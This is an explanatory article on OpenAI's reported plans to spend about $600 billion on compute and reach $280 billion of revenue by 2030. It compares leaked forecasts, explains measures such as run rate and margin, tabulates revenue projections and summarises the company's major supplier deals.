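# OpenAI's plan to spend $600 billion on computing and earn $280 billion a year by 2030

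## What OpenAI told investors in February 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It is now a business controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and Microsoft is a large shareholder. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030 and expected more than $280 billion of revenue that year. Its revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so sales would have to grow more than twentyfold in five years. OpenAI is a private company and does not publish full accounts. Nearly all the available figures about the plan come from leaks, other companies' disclosures or outside estimates, and they often conflict.

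OpenAI sells access to AI models. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), lists subscriptions for consumers and for teams at work, a free version of ChatGPT that earns money from advertising and shopping, and an API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models for a fee based on usage.

All of this depends on compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models need and, by extension, the money spent on them. Training means building a model, and OpenAI pays for it before the model has earned anything. Inference means running the finished model each time somebody asks it something, so its cost rises with use. Unlike a conventional software firm, OpenAI cannot serve one more customer for almost nothing. Training costs even more than inference. *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*,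 in The Decoder, summarises internal forecasts from early 2026 in which OpenAI expected training alone to cost slightly more than its entire revenue, at $32 billion against $30 billion that year and around $65 billion against some $62 billion in 2027.

OpenAI's public case for spending on this scale is Friar's argument that compute drives sales as well as costs. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (the industry measures data centres by the power they draw), while annualised revenue went from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar concludes that more compute in those years would have brought in customers and money faster. Three years of figures don't establish this, because a company whose product sells well buys more capacity, so capacity and revenue would rise together even if demand alone drove sales. Friar also concedes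 in the same post that capacity sometimes runs ahead of usage. At the 2025 ratio of roughly $10.5 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt, sales of $280 billion would take about 27 gigawatts.

### The reports of 20 February

The figures came out on a Friday, and CNBC was the first to publish the revenue estimate. In *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, Ghaffary (2026) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI expected revenue above $280 billion in 2030 and about $600 billion of spending by then. Both numbers came from one person, who asked for anonymity because the matter was private. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, described the $600 billion as total compute spending through 2030. It also reported that consumers and businesses would contribute nearly equal parts of the 2030 revenue, that revenue in 2025 had been $13 billion, and that OpenAI was preparing a stock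 market listing that could value it at up to $1 trillion.

Three newsrooms reported the same numbers on the same day, but they may all have relied on one person or one slide deck. The Information's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* is better evidence, because its reporters worked from the company's financial forecasts. The Decoder's summary of that story breaks down the revenue for 2030: around $150 billion from the consumer business, $70 billion from ChatGPT for companies, $47.5 billion from the API and $15 billion from hardware and other new products. The total is $282.5 billion, very probably the "more than $280 billion" in the other reports. The business lines come to $117.5 billion, so calling consumer and business revenue "nearly equal" is a little generous. There is therefore good reason to believe that OpenAI was giving investors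 this forecast. This doesn't show that the forecast is sound, and OpenAI was asking those investors for money. Ghaffary notes that a funding round of more than $100 billion was then close to finishing its first phase.

The spending figure also replaced a much larger one. OpenAI had earlier spoken of commitments above $1.4 trillion "in the coming years", without giving an end date, so the new figure of $600 billion by 2030 differs in both amount and period.

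The $600 billion covers several years of compute spending, while the $280 billion is revenue for 2030 alone, so comparing them directly is misleading. OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion for 2026 and about $62 billion for 2027. If revenue then grew at a steady rate to $280 billion, it would be about $102 billion in 2028 and $169 billion in 2029, for a five-year total of roughly $640 billion. That is somewhat more than the $600 billion for compute and somewhat less than the $665 billion that The Information found in the forecasts for running and training AI, so little or nothing would be left for salaries, marketing and other expenses. More than two fifths of the revenue would also arrive in 2030, while Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance.

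The trillion-dollar valuation came from a Reuters report published four months before February 2026, *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025). An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Three people familiar with the matter described preliminary discussions about raising at least $60 billion, and they warned that the amounts and timing could change. OpenAI's spokesperson said on the record that an IPO was not the company's focus and that it "could not possibly have set a date". The $1 trillion figure was an upper estimate from early talks, and no buyer had offered that price.

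The listing matters here mainly because it would require OpenAI to disclose its finances. A company that wants to sell shares in the United States files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, the document that goes to everyone who buys. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), the prospectus must describe the business, its financial condition and its risks, and must include audited financial statements. In June, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent in a draft, expected the news to leak and had not decided on timing. The draft is confidential, so outsiders have no prospectus to read. By early December, OpenAI planned to go public sometime in 2027, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

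### Revenue, run rate, margin and burn

Until the prospectus appears, readers of the news get a handful of measures that sound alike. An invented firm helps to keep them apart.

Suppose a small company sells a translation service. Customers pay it $1 million a month from January to June and $3 million a month from July to December. Over the year, it pays $12 million to run the computers that do the translating, including $4 million for people on free trials. Its staff cost $18 million, $6 million of which is paid in company shares. On December 31, it pays $3 million for new computers, a cost that its accounts will spread over later years.

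| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for the year | 6 × $1m + 6 × $3m | $24m |
| Run rate in December | 12 × $3m | $36m |
| Gross margin | ($24m − $12m) ÷ $24m | 50% |
| Margin counting only paying users' costs | ($24m − $8m) ÷ $24m | 67% |
| Operating loss | $12m + $18m − $24m | $6m |
| Cash burn | ($12m + $12m + $3m) − $24m | $3m |

Revenue is the sales a company books over a stated period. A run rate, or annualised revenue, is sales from a recent period scaled up to twelve months. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, which for an AI company is mainly inference. Cash burn is the amount by which cash spent exceeds cash received. The owner of this firm could truthfully call it a $36 million business with a 67% margin that burns $3 million a year, while a sceptic could truthfully call it a $24 million business with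 a 50% margin that loses $6 million.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 vary similarly. Friar's post gives an annualised run rate of more than $20 billion, while booked revenue for the year was $13.1 billion, according to the forecasts that The Decoder summarises. Growth to $280 billion would be about fourteenfold from the run rate and over twentyfold from booked revenue, and only the latter compares one year's revenue with another's.

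It is not entirely clear how OpenAI calculates its run rate. Forlini writes that companies typically extrapolate from the sales of a quarter, a month or even a single day, and reports that OpenAI declined to comment on its method. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), gives a fuller description. OpenAI takes the money from active subscriptions in a given period and adds a projection, based on recent data, of how much customers will use its products over a year. The run rate therefore includes a forecast, though people tend to read it as a fact about sales. The choice of period matters too. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), Friar quoted that rate for ChatGPT's advertising just after Cyber Monday, and put it at $2 billion before the holiday period. Annualizing a seasonal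 spike raised the figure by half.

OpenAI's margin also depends on the definition used. The Decoder reports an "adjusted" gross margin of 33% for 2025, down from 40% the year before. OpenAI tracks an internal "compute margin" too, which Fortune (2025) describes as the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. Excluding the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, who are most of its users, makes this percentage higher. A reader who compares an earlier gross margin with a later compute margin may think that the business has improved when only the definition has changed.

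### Why the sources give different numbers

The largest discrepancy is in how much OpenAI spent in 2025. Reuters wrote in February that it had "spent" $8 billion, but four months later the Financial Times reported $34 billion. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) compares the latter figure with $13 billion of revenue. The two spending figures can both be right. The forecasts in The Decoder's summary list $8 billion as the cash burn for 2025, so Reuters' source was almost certainly giving the amount by which cash going out exceeded cash coming in, while the $34 billion is spending before any revenue is subtracted. Subtracting revenue leaves $21 billion, which is still far more than $8 billion. Costs that a company pays in shares, or books now and pays later, can account for a difference of that kind.

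Accounts of this sort are the most reliable evidence about the past, because an auditor checks them against common rules, but they don't cover 2030. The company's own forecasts do, but they come from people who know the business and also want to raise money for it, and they go out of date fast. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that a presentation from July had already raised the compute figure by more than 40%. Even in February, the version for investors that reached Bloomberg gave $600 billion, while the forecasts that reached The Information gave $665 billion. The labels differ slightly ("compute" in one case, "running and training its AI" in the other), but neither story reconciles the figures, and the $65 billion gap is too large to be due to rounding.

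Analysts can also estimate OpenAI's spending without its help, by adding up its contracts with suppliers such as Oracle and Microsoft, which are publicly traded and must disclose large deals. Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein did this in November 2026 and arrived at $614 billion of infrastructure spending by 2030, according to Yang (2026) in the Chinese outlet DoNews. That is close to the February target, but it measures something different. The calculation assumes that every contract it identifies runs to plan, although data centres sometimes open late and customers sometimes cancel. It also leaves out contracts OpenAI has yet to sign, and it counts only the part of each contract that falls before the end of 2030. Many of the contracts run for five to eight years, so their total face value is larger.

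Banks also build their own models. In November 2025, three months before OpenAI's $600 billion figure became public, Fortune (2025) reported that HSBC's analysts put the company's cloud and AI infrastructure costs at $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030. The maker of such a model isn't selling OpenAI's shares to the reader and can state its assumptions openly. But the model takes many of its inputs from the company's announcements, and HSBC made its estimate when OpenAI's current plan was the $1.4 trillion one.

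Market prices are the hardest evidence to interpret. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so investors' doubts about it show up in its suppliers' share prices. On 4 December 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, fell 12% and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%. Investors evidently took the report seriously. But as Forlini points out, Nvidia's chief executive had been through a bruising Senate hearing the day before, and nobody can tell from the price how much of the fall was due to the news about OpenAI.

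## Company forecasts: revenue in 2030

OpenAI has given investors at least four forecasts of its revenue in 2030, each higher than the one before. The earliest to leak, from early 2025, was $174 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion*. OpenAI's sales the year before had been about $4 billion. That autumn, Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, put the 2030 figure at about $200 billion. The Information later gave the exact total in the February 2026 forecast as $284 billion. Stan reports that in July OpenAI used $350 billion in a presentation for a computing deal. The latest figures, reported in December, extend only to 2027. OpenAI expected revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn,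 says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

| Forecast made in | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $29bn | $54bn | $86bn | $125bn | $174bn |
| Autumn 2025 | – | – | about $99bn (implied) | – | about $200bn |
| February 2026 | $30bn | about $62bn | – | – | $284bn |
| July 2026 | about $36bn | – | – | – | $350bn |
| December 2026 | $35bn | about $105bn | – | – | – |

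A dash means the figure has not been published. The $99 billion in revenue for 2028 is calculated from OpenAI's expected operating loss of about $74 billion that year, which Smith describes as roughly three quarters of revenue.

Between early 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2026 by 3%, for 2027 by 15% and for 2030 by more than 60%. Nearly all the added revenue was in years too far off for anyone to check the forecasts soon. The December revision, by contrast, adds about 70% to the February figure for 2027, and investors will know within about a year whether it was right.

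OpenAI raised its five-year revenue outlook by about 27% in February, according to The Information, which attributed the increase to ChatGPT subscriptions, AI models and newer lines such as advertising and hardware. Ghaffary pointed to strong subscription sales. What OpenAI expected to sell explains the increase better than its 2025 results, which cannot explain much of it because revenue beat the company's own forecast by only $100 million, or less than 1%. ChatGPT had also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Decoder reports that it had 910 million, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that growth had returned to 10% a month.

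### What OpenAI expects to sell

Advertising is probably the largest item in the February forecast, although the breakdown doesn't list it separately. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The Information put the 2030 figure at $102 billion.

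The February breakdown adds up to $282.5 billion, close to The Information's total of $284 billion, so the February and April reports very likely describe the same forecast. In the February breakdown, only the $150 billion consumer line is large enough to include $102 billion of advertising. That would leave about $48 billion from consumers themselves, mainly for subscriptions.

| Source of revenue | 2030 | Share of total |
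|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $102bn | 36% |
| ChatGPT for companies | $70bn | 25% |
| Subscriptions and other consumer sales (by subtraction) | about $48bn | 17% |
| API | $47.5bn | 17% |
| Hardware and other new products | $15bn | 5% |

About two thirds of the "consumer" revenue would therefore come from advertisers. Advertising also seems to account for most of the increase in the 2030 revenue forecast since autumn. In November 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects to Have 220 Million Paid Subscribers by 2030*, OpenAI expected about 20% of its revenue to come from new shopping and advertising products. If that share referred to 2030, it meant roughly $40 billion out of $200 billion. A few months later, the forecast for advertising alone was about $60 billion higher than that, a difference equal to about three quarters of the rise in total forecast revenue. OpenAI had only begun testing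 advertisements in February 2026.

According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI projects its advertising business will hit $102B in revenue by 2030* (2026), OpenAI based its advertising forecast on revenue per user rising about seventeenfold, from $3.50 in 2026 to $12 in 2027 and nearly $60 in 2030, about what Meta earns per user today. Dividing the projected advertising revenue by these amounts gives an audience of about 690 million people in 2026 and 1.7 billion in 2030, about two and a half times as many.

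One argument for such a rise, made by Axios, is that people often tell a chatbot exactly what they want to buy, whereas Google and Meta have to infer much of it. The market is also large enough. Sophia, writing for Reuters, puts 2025 advertising revenue at $295 billion for Google and $196 billion for Meta. But OpenAI would have to build a business half the size of Meta's in under five years, and it has started behind schedule. The research firm Sacra put ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion in August 2026, and Friar put it at $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Even if ChatGPT had earned at the August rate from January to August and at the Cyber Monday rate from September to December, advertising would bring in about $1.7 billion in 2026, well short of the $2.4 billion to $2.5 billion forecast.

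The subscription target looks less demanding, though it depends on price. In November 2025, OpenAI assumed it would have 220 million paying subscribers by 2030, or 8.5% of weekly users, up from 5%. Each would have to pay about $18 a month to bring in $48 billion a year. But Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* describes a forecast in which customers shift from the $20 plan to an $8 plan with advertisements. At $8 a month, 220 million subscribers would pay only $21 billion a year. OpenAI may have raised its subscriber target since November, because the 122 million forecast for 2026 is already more than half of the 2030 number.

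On paper, sales to companies need to grow the most, since ChatGPT for businesses earned just $2 billion in 2025 and would need to grow 35-fold, but they are also doing best. Sacra estimates that business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue in 2026, and that by mid-August their annualised spending had risen 50% since the start of the quarter, against 35% for the company as a whole. Although OpenAI's sales have been shifting towards companies, the February forecast puts business sales at only about 42% of revenue in 2030 and relies on a later shift towards advertising. OpenAI could still reach the forecast total if higher business sales made up for lower advertising sales.

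OpenAI has changed its forecasts for individual products before. In early 2025, it expected about $28 billion in 2029 from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf, at prices of $2,000 to $20,000 a month. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks* reports that later that year the company lowered its API forecasts and was considering building agents into ChatGPT instead of selling them separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that OpenAI still expected total revenue to rise. The February breakdown has no separate line for agents, and the API forecast has risen again, to $47.5 billion. Some of this is normal for a young company that is finding out what customers want, but it makes the individual 2030 figures provisional, and their total can't be much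 more certain.

### The growth this requires

Revenue would have to grow an average of about 85% a year to rise from $13.1 billion to $280 billion in five years. In its February forecast, OpenAI expected faster growth at first, with revenue rising 129% in 2026 and 107% in 2027. Revenue would then have to grow about 65% a year to reach $280 billion in 2030.

Because growth compounds, a slightly lower annual rate would leave revenue in 2030 far below the $280 billion forecast. If revenue grew 70% a year instead of 85%, it would reach $186 billion. At 60%, it would reach $137 billion, less than half the forecast. Either growth rate would be extraordinary for a company of this size, but the revenue would not pay for the same computing plan.

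Most of the growth would have to come from earning more per user. OpenAI's target is 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, about three times the 910 million it had in February and around a third of the world's population. Revenue per weekly user would also have to rise about sevenfold, from about $14 a year to $103. That average includes spending by companies, so it isn't what a typical person would pay.

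For the $600 billion of compute, total revenue over the five years matters more than revenue in 2030. The total of roughly $640 billion for 2026–2030 is an interpolation that assumes steady growth after 2027, and OpenAI may have assumed a different path. Its early 2025 forecast had growth slowing every year, from 59% in 2028 to 39% in 2030. If growth in the February forecast slows in the same pattern, revenue would be about $113 billion in 2028 and $183 billion in 2029, and the five-year total would be closer to $670 billion. The $600 billion of compute would equal about 94% of total revenue if growth is steady and 90% if it slows.

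The same method gives a worse result for the July figures. Steady growth from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 adds up to about $760 billion, less than the $856 billion for computing and infrastructure in the same presentation. If revenue instead reaches the December figure of $105 billion in 2027 and then grows steadily to $350 billion, the five-year total rises to about $880 billion. From $105 billion, revenue would need to grow only 39% a year to reach the original $280 billion, so how plausible the 2030 forecasts are now depends largely on the 2027 figure.

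### Whether more compute brings more sales

OpenAI says it can grow this fast because a lack of computing capacity has been holding it back. Friar describes a cycle in which compute allows better models, which lead to better products and more customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. She writes that revenue "directly tracks available compute", and annualised revenue per gigawatt did stay between $10 billion and about $10.5 billion from 2023 to 2025.

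There is also some direct evidence of a shortage. The Decoder reports that demand for ChatGPT and the API exceeded OpenAI's expectations in 2025, and that the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. OpenAI probably lost sales for lack of machines, so Friar's claim that more compute would have brought in more revenue is plausible for 2025.

The claim is much harder to extend to 2030. Suppose that one gigawatt can support $10 billion of sales. OpenAI's revenue is then the smaller of $10 billion times its gigawatts and the amount customers want to buy at its prices. As long as customers want more than OpenAI can supply, revenue rises in proportion to capacity. Once capacity exceeds demand, another gigawatt adds costs but no sales. Figures from three years of shortage would form the straight line that Friar describes, but they would not show how much customers will want in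 2030.

Friar's comparison uses total capacity and doesn't separate training from inference, which affect revenue differently. OpenAI needs inference capacity to answer requests, so a shortage limits sales directly. Training raises revenue indirectly, and only if the new model is good enough to attract customers or lead them to pay more, while competitors are training new models at the same time. Of the $665 billion in the February forecasts, nearly $440 billion, or about two thirds, was for training.

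*Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. Friar's figures work out at about $10 million for OpenAI, which suggests that revenue per megawatt is not fixed. The two numbers may not be comparable, since Anthropic's is a peak and seems to cover only inference capacity. Still, the gap is fivefold, so prices, products and efficiency could matter more than the number of machines. The same quotation puts the basic cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt. If OpenAI kept earning $10 million per megawatt, it could grow exactly as Friar describes and lose money on all the capacity it added, so revenue per megawatt has to rise for the plan to work.

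OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), yet its revenue forecast for the year fell from about $36 billion in July to $35 billion in December. This is some evidence against Friar's argument but doesn't refute it, because much of the money may have gone on capacity that hasn't opened yet. All-In's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026), a June podcast interview, puts the delay between investment and revenue at two to three years.

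Because of that delay, OpenAI has to order the computing capacity for 2029 in about 2026 or 2027, when its only guide to demand in 2029 is its own forecast. If that forecast assumes that sales will follow capacity, the reasoning is circular. Friar responds that OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears and keeps its contracts flexible. The revenue forecasts don't show how flexible those contracts are.

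### How far to trust forecasts made for investors

OpenAI's short-range revenue forecasts have a good record. In early 2025 it expected $13 billion for that year and $29 billion for 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, and it now expects about $35 billion for 2026. Some sceptics dismissed its forecasts too quickly. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called the 2029 forecast "fantasy" because it required revenue to double every year for five years. Revenue more than doubled in 2025, and OpenAI expects it to do so again in 2026.

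This record supports the forecast for the coming year more than the one for 2030. Doubling from $4 billion takes far fewer new customers than doubling from $140 billion, and the later years depend on businesses, such as advertising and hardware, that barely existed when OpenAI made the forecasts. The company has also been much worse at predicting its costs than its revenue. Its estimate of cash burn in 2026 rose from $8 billion in early 2025 to $45 billion by December 2026. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, recalled in April that Jim Chanos, a well-known sceptic, had suggested the revenue forecasts for 2030 were perhaps "just guesses". Peers argued that nobody could take them seriously and that OpenAI should stop issuing them.

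OpenAI's forecasts are somewhat more than guesses, because they are built from product lines, user numbers and prices. Investors can compare each assumption with results, as with the advertising revenue that is running late. The forecasts are also good evidence of what OpenAI's managers are planning for, and they matter even if they are wrong, because the company uses them to decide how much computing capacity to order. They are poor evidence of what customers will do, because each time OpenAI had a funding round or a deal at stake and so had reason to show a high number. It also had much less reason to avoid overestimating revenue for 2030 than for 2027, when a shortfall would embarrass it in front of the same investors fairly soon.

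The $105 billion forecast for 2027 therefore deserves more attention than the 2030 figures. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $50 billion in September and that the company expected it to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. If annualised revenue starts 2027 at $70 billion and rises in a straight line, it must reach $140 billion by December for OpenAI to book $105 billion over the year. The Wall Street Journal reported that revenue stalled in the autumn. If that leaves annualised revenue at $50 billion at the start of 2027, it must reach $160 billion by December.

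## Compute spending: targets and signed contracts

OpenAI's forecasts of its 2030 revenue have only gone up. In less than a year, its figures for compute spending went from just over $150 billion to $1.4 trillion, down to $600 billion and back up to $856 billion. The plans changed much less than the figures did, because most of the variation comes from differences in what was counted and over what period.

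### The $1.4 trillion

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, or roughly 30 gigawatts. The total included deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and other partners, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend*, which relays a report by Axios. A new agreement with Microsoft had just loosened financial restrictions on OpenAI, according to The Express Tribune's *Trillion-dollar vision for AI age* (2025). In a post nine days after the livestream, quoted by Bort (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*, Altman wrote of commitments "over the next 8 years", which runs to about the end of 2033.

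The "committed" $1.4 trillion looks more like an estimate of building costs than a sum of signed contract prices. For 30 gigawatts, it works out to $47 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's executives were then putting the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. That article's own total, from earlier in October, was about $1 trillion for just over 20 gigawatts, also close to $50 billion per gigawatt. Both totals could come from multiplying gigawatts by a standard price.

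Published contract prices add up to about $610 billion, or 44% of Altman's figure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar Compute Web Blurs the Lines Between Procurement and Investment* lists about $300 billion with Oracle, $38 billion with Amazon and up to $22.4 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave. Microsoft's $250 billion makes up the rest. The article also mistakenly lists up to $100 billion "with Nvidia" as OpenAI's spending, when Nvidia was going to invest that money in OpenAI.

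Tunguz separately added up OpenAI's deals and got $1.15 trillion for 2025 to 2035. If he used the published amounts for the five companies above, the remaining $440 billion or so is presumably his estimate for chips from AMD and Broadcom, whose deals had no published price. His total is $250 billion lower than Altman's $1.4 trillion, even though it covers a longer period. OpenAI has not published the list behind Altman's figure, so outsiders can't explain the difference.

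Adding up announcements also risks counting the same capacity twice. OpenAI's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom cover 26 gigawatts of chips, which have to be installed in data centres, and Oracle alone is supposed to provide about 6 gigawatts of data centres. Together these come to 32 gigawatts, before counting anything from Microsoft or Amazon, so Altman's figure of 30 gigawatts probably leaves out some of the overlap.

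In the same livestream, Altman talked about building a gigawatt of capacity every week, which was not part of the $1.4 trillion. Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream* reports that he said OpenAI was "not committed to this yet" and hoped to bring the cost down to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the five-year life of the equipment. That would be less than half the price implied by the existing deals.

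### Spending through 2030

The other figures for compute all stop in 2030.

| Date of figure | Amount | Period | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over $150bn | 2025–2030 | computing costs |
| October 2025 | $1.4tn | about eight years | infrastructure, about 30 GW |
| February 2026 | about $600bn | through 2030 | total compute spend |
| February 2026 | $665bn | through 2030 | running and training AI |
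| July 2026 | about $750bn | through 2030 | computing power |
| July 2026 | about $856bn | 2026–2030 | compute and infrastructure |

Different end dates explain much of the gap between $1.4 trillion and $600 billion. If spending grew by about 23% a year from 2026 to 2033 and totaled $1.4 trillion, OpenAI would spend $600 billion by the end of 2030 and the other $800 billion from 2031 to 2033. OpenAI expects to grow much faster than 23% a year, so the two figures can describe the same plan.

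The figures also differ in whose spending they count. Babu and Rooprai (2026), in *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030, source says*, describe the $1.4 trillion as money to "develop" 30 gigawatts, which is a builder's job, whereas OpenAI mostly rents. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion on a one-gigawatt data centre that opens at the start of 2029, and OpenAI rents all of it for five years at $12 billion a year. By the end of 2030, the developer has spent $50 billion and OpenAI has paid $24 billion on a $60 billion contract. A news story could give any of these three numbers as the cost of the same gigawatt.

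OpenAI chose to rely on its partners' borrowing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior OpenAI executive describing the strategy as "How does [OpenAI] leverage other people's balance sheets?"

A rough calculation shows that $600 billion could pay for the full 30 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If its capacity grew by the same percentage every year and reached 30 gigawatts at the end of 2030, OpenAI would use about 51 gigawatt-years over the five years (a gigawatt-year is one gigawatt for one year). At $12 billion per gigawatt-year, which is within the $10 billion to $15 billion range that Tunguz quoted for the basic cost of compute, that would cost about $610 billion. If capacity instead rose by the same amount every year to reach 30 gigawatts, OpenAI would use about 80 gigawatt-years and pay around $960 billion.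 The 2026 figures range from $600 billion to $856 billion, and differences in when capacity opens could alone explain a gap of that size.

At the same price of $12 billion per gigawatt, thirty gigawatts would cost $360 billion a year after 2030, well above the $280 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2030. Even at $10 billion per gigawatt, the cost would be $300 billion a year, so either compute has to get cheaper or OpenAI has to earn a lot more from it.

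### Whether February was a cut

Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI changed the definition of its spending figure in February and did not cut the plan. Shi (2026), writing for the Chinese news service Cailian Press, says Friar adopted the new basis after the $1.4 trillion figure had worried the market. Shi notes that the new figure covers fewer years and only compute, while Altman's covered AI infrastructure in general. OpenAI also kept its capacity target. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, the same number Altman had given in October without saying when it would all open.

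OpenAI's forecast of its compute costs had risen steeply. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that the company expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. Five months later, in February, it was telling investors $600 billion. The September figure may have left out some categories, but the definitions would have to differ greatly to account for a $450 billion increase. An investor who had seen only the company's private forecasts would have seen the February figure as a fourfold increase.

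Some signs point to a real reduction. According to Fortune, HSBC's analysts thought in November 2025 that OpenAI was aiming for 36 gigawatts by the end of the decade, a fifth more than April's target of 30. Nvidia's planned investment shrank at about the same time. So OpenAI may have trimmed the most speculative part of its plans, but by far less than the $800 billion that a direct comparison of the two headlines suggests.

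The $65 billion gap between the two February figures is still unexplained. The $665 billion that The Information reported might include 2025 while the $600 billion does not, but that would account for at most about half of the gap, because OpenAI spent $34 billion in total that year.

### The increases since February

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had raised its projection to about $750 billion. The opening of the report, carried by the news site OODA Loop, cites a single person with knowledge of the projections. The report attributed the rise to new agreements with cloud providers and said this spending had caused tension between Altman and Friar.

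The Journal had written of computing power, but other outlets then described the same number differently. Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) called it spending on data centres, and eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center* called it infrastructure spending. These labels may come from editors and not from OpenAI, so a different label doesn't necessarily mean a different kind of spending.

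The size of the July increase depends on the starting point. The Journal calculated a 25% rise from $600 billion, and Parekh a 13% rise from $665 billion. OpenAI added $100 billion to its Amazon contract in late February, and if it spends this evenly over eight years, about $60 billion falls before 2031. It also announced a $20 billion data centre in Georgia. Together these additions account for about $80 billion, nearly all of the rise from $665 billion but only a little over half of the rise from $600 billion. This is slight evidence for Parekh's starting point, but OpenAI was already negotiating with Amazon when the February figures came out and may have included the deal in them.

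The $856 billion figure comes from the presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. It is about as old as the $750 billion figure but more than $100 billion higher. Stan warns that "computing power and infrastructure" may be a wider category than compute. The most obvious explanation for the difference is the cost of building OpenAI's own data centres, but Shi reports that the $750 billion already reflects OpenAI's efforts to build for itself, which makes this less likely. OpenAI may also have assumed faster construction when showing its plans to a supplier. Nobody has published a breakdown that would explain the difference.

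### The main deals

OpenAI's largest supply deals differ too much in form for their headline sizes to be meaningfully added together, and several had no stated price. The terms below for AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras are those the companies announced in October 2025 and January 2026. The duration of the Oracle contract comes from a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report.

| Partner | Size | Duration | Start | Conditions and changes |
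|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (with SoftBank, Oracle and others) | up to $500bn | four years | January 2025 | Overlaps with the Oracle contract; in difficulty by July 2026 |
| Oracle | about $300bn for 4.5 GW | about five years | 2027 | Most sites still in development in July 2026 |
| Microsoft | $250bn | no public timetable | – | Comes on top of earlier cloud spending |
| Amazon | $138bn | eight years | November 2025 | Up from $38bn over seven years; includes 2 GW of Amazon's own chips |
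| CoreWeave | up to $22.4bn | five years for the first contract | 2025 | Three contracts, all from 2025 |
| Nvidia | 10 GW | not fixed | late 2026 | Letter of intent; planned investment fell from $100bn to $30bn |
| AMD | 6 GW | several generations of chips | late 2026 | One gigawatt first, the rest in stages |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | to the end of 2029 | late 2026 | Term sheet for chips that OpenAI designs |
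| Cerebras | over $10bn for 0.75 GW | to 2028 | 2026 | Capacity arrives in stages |

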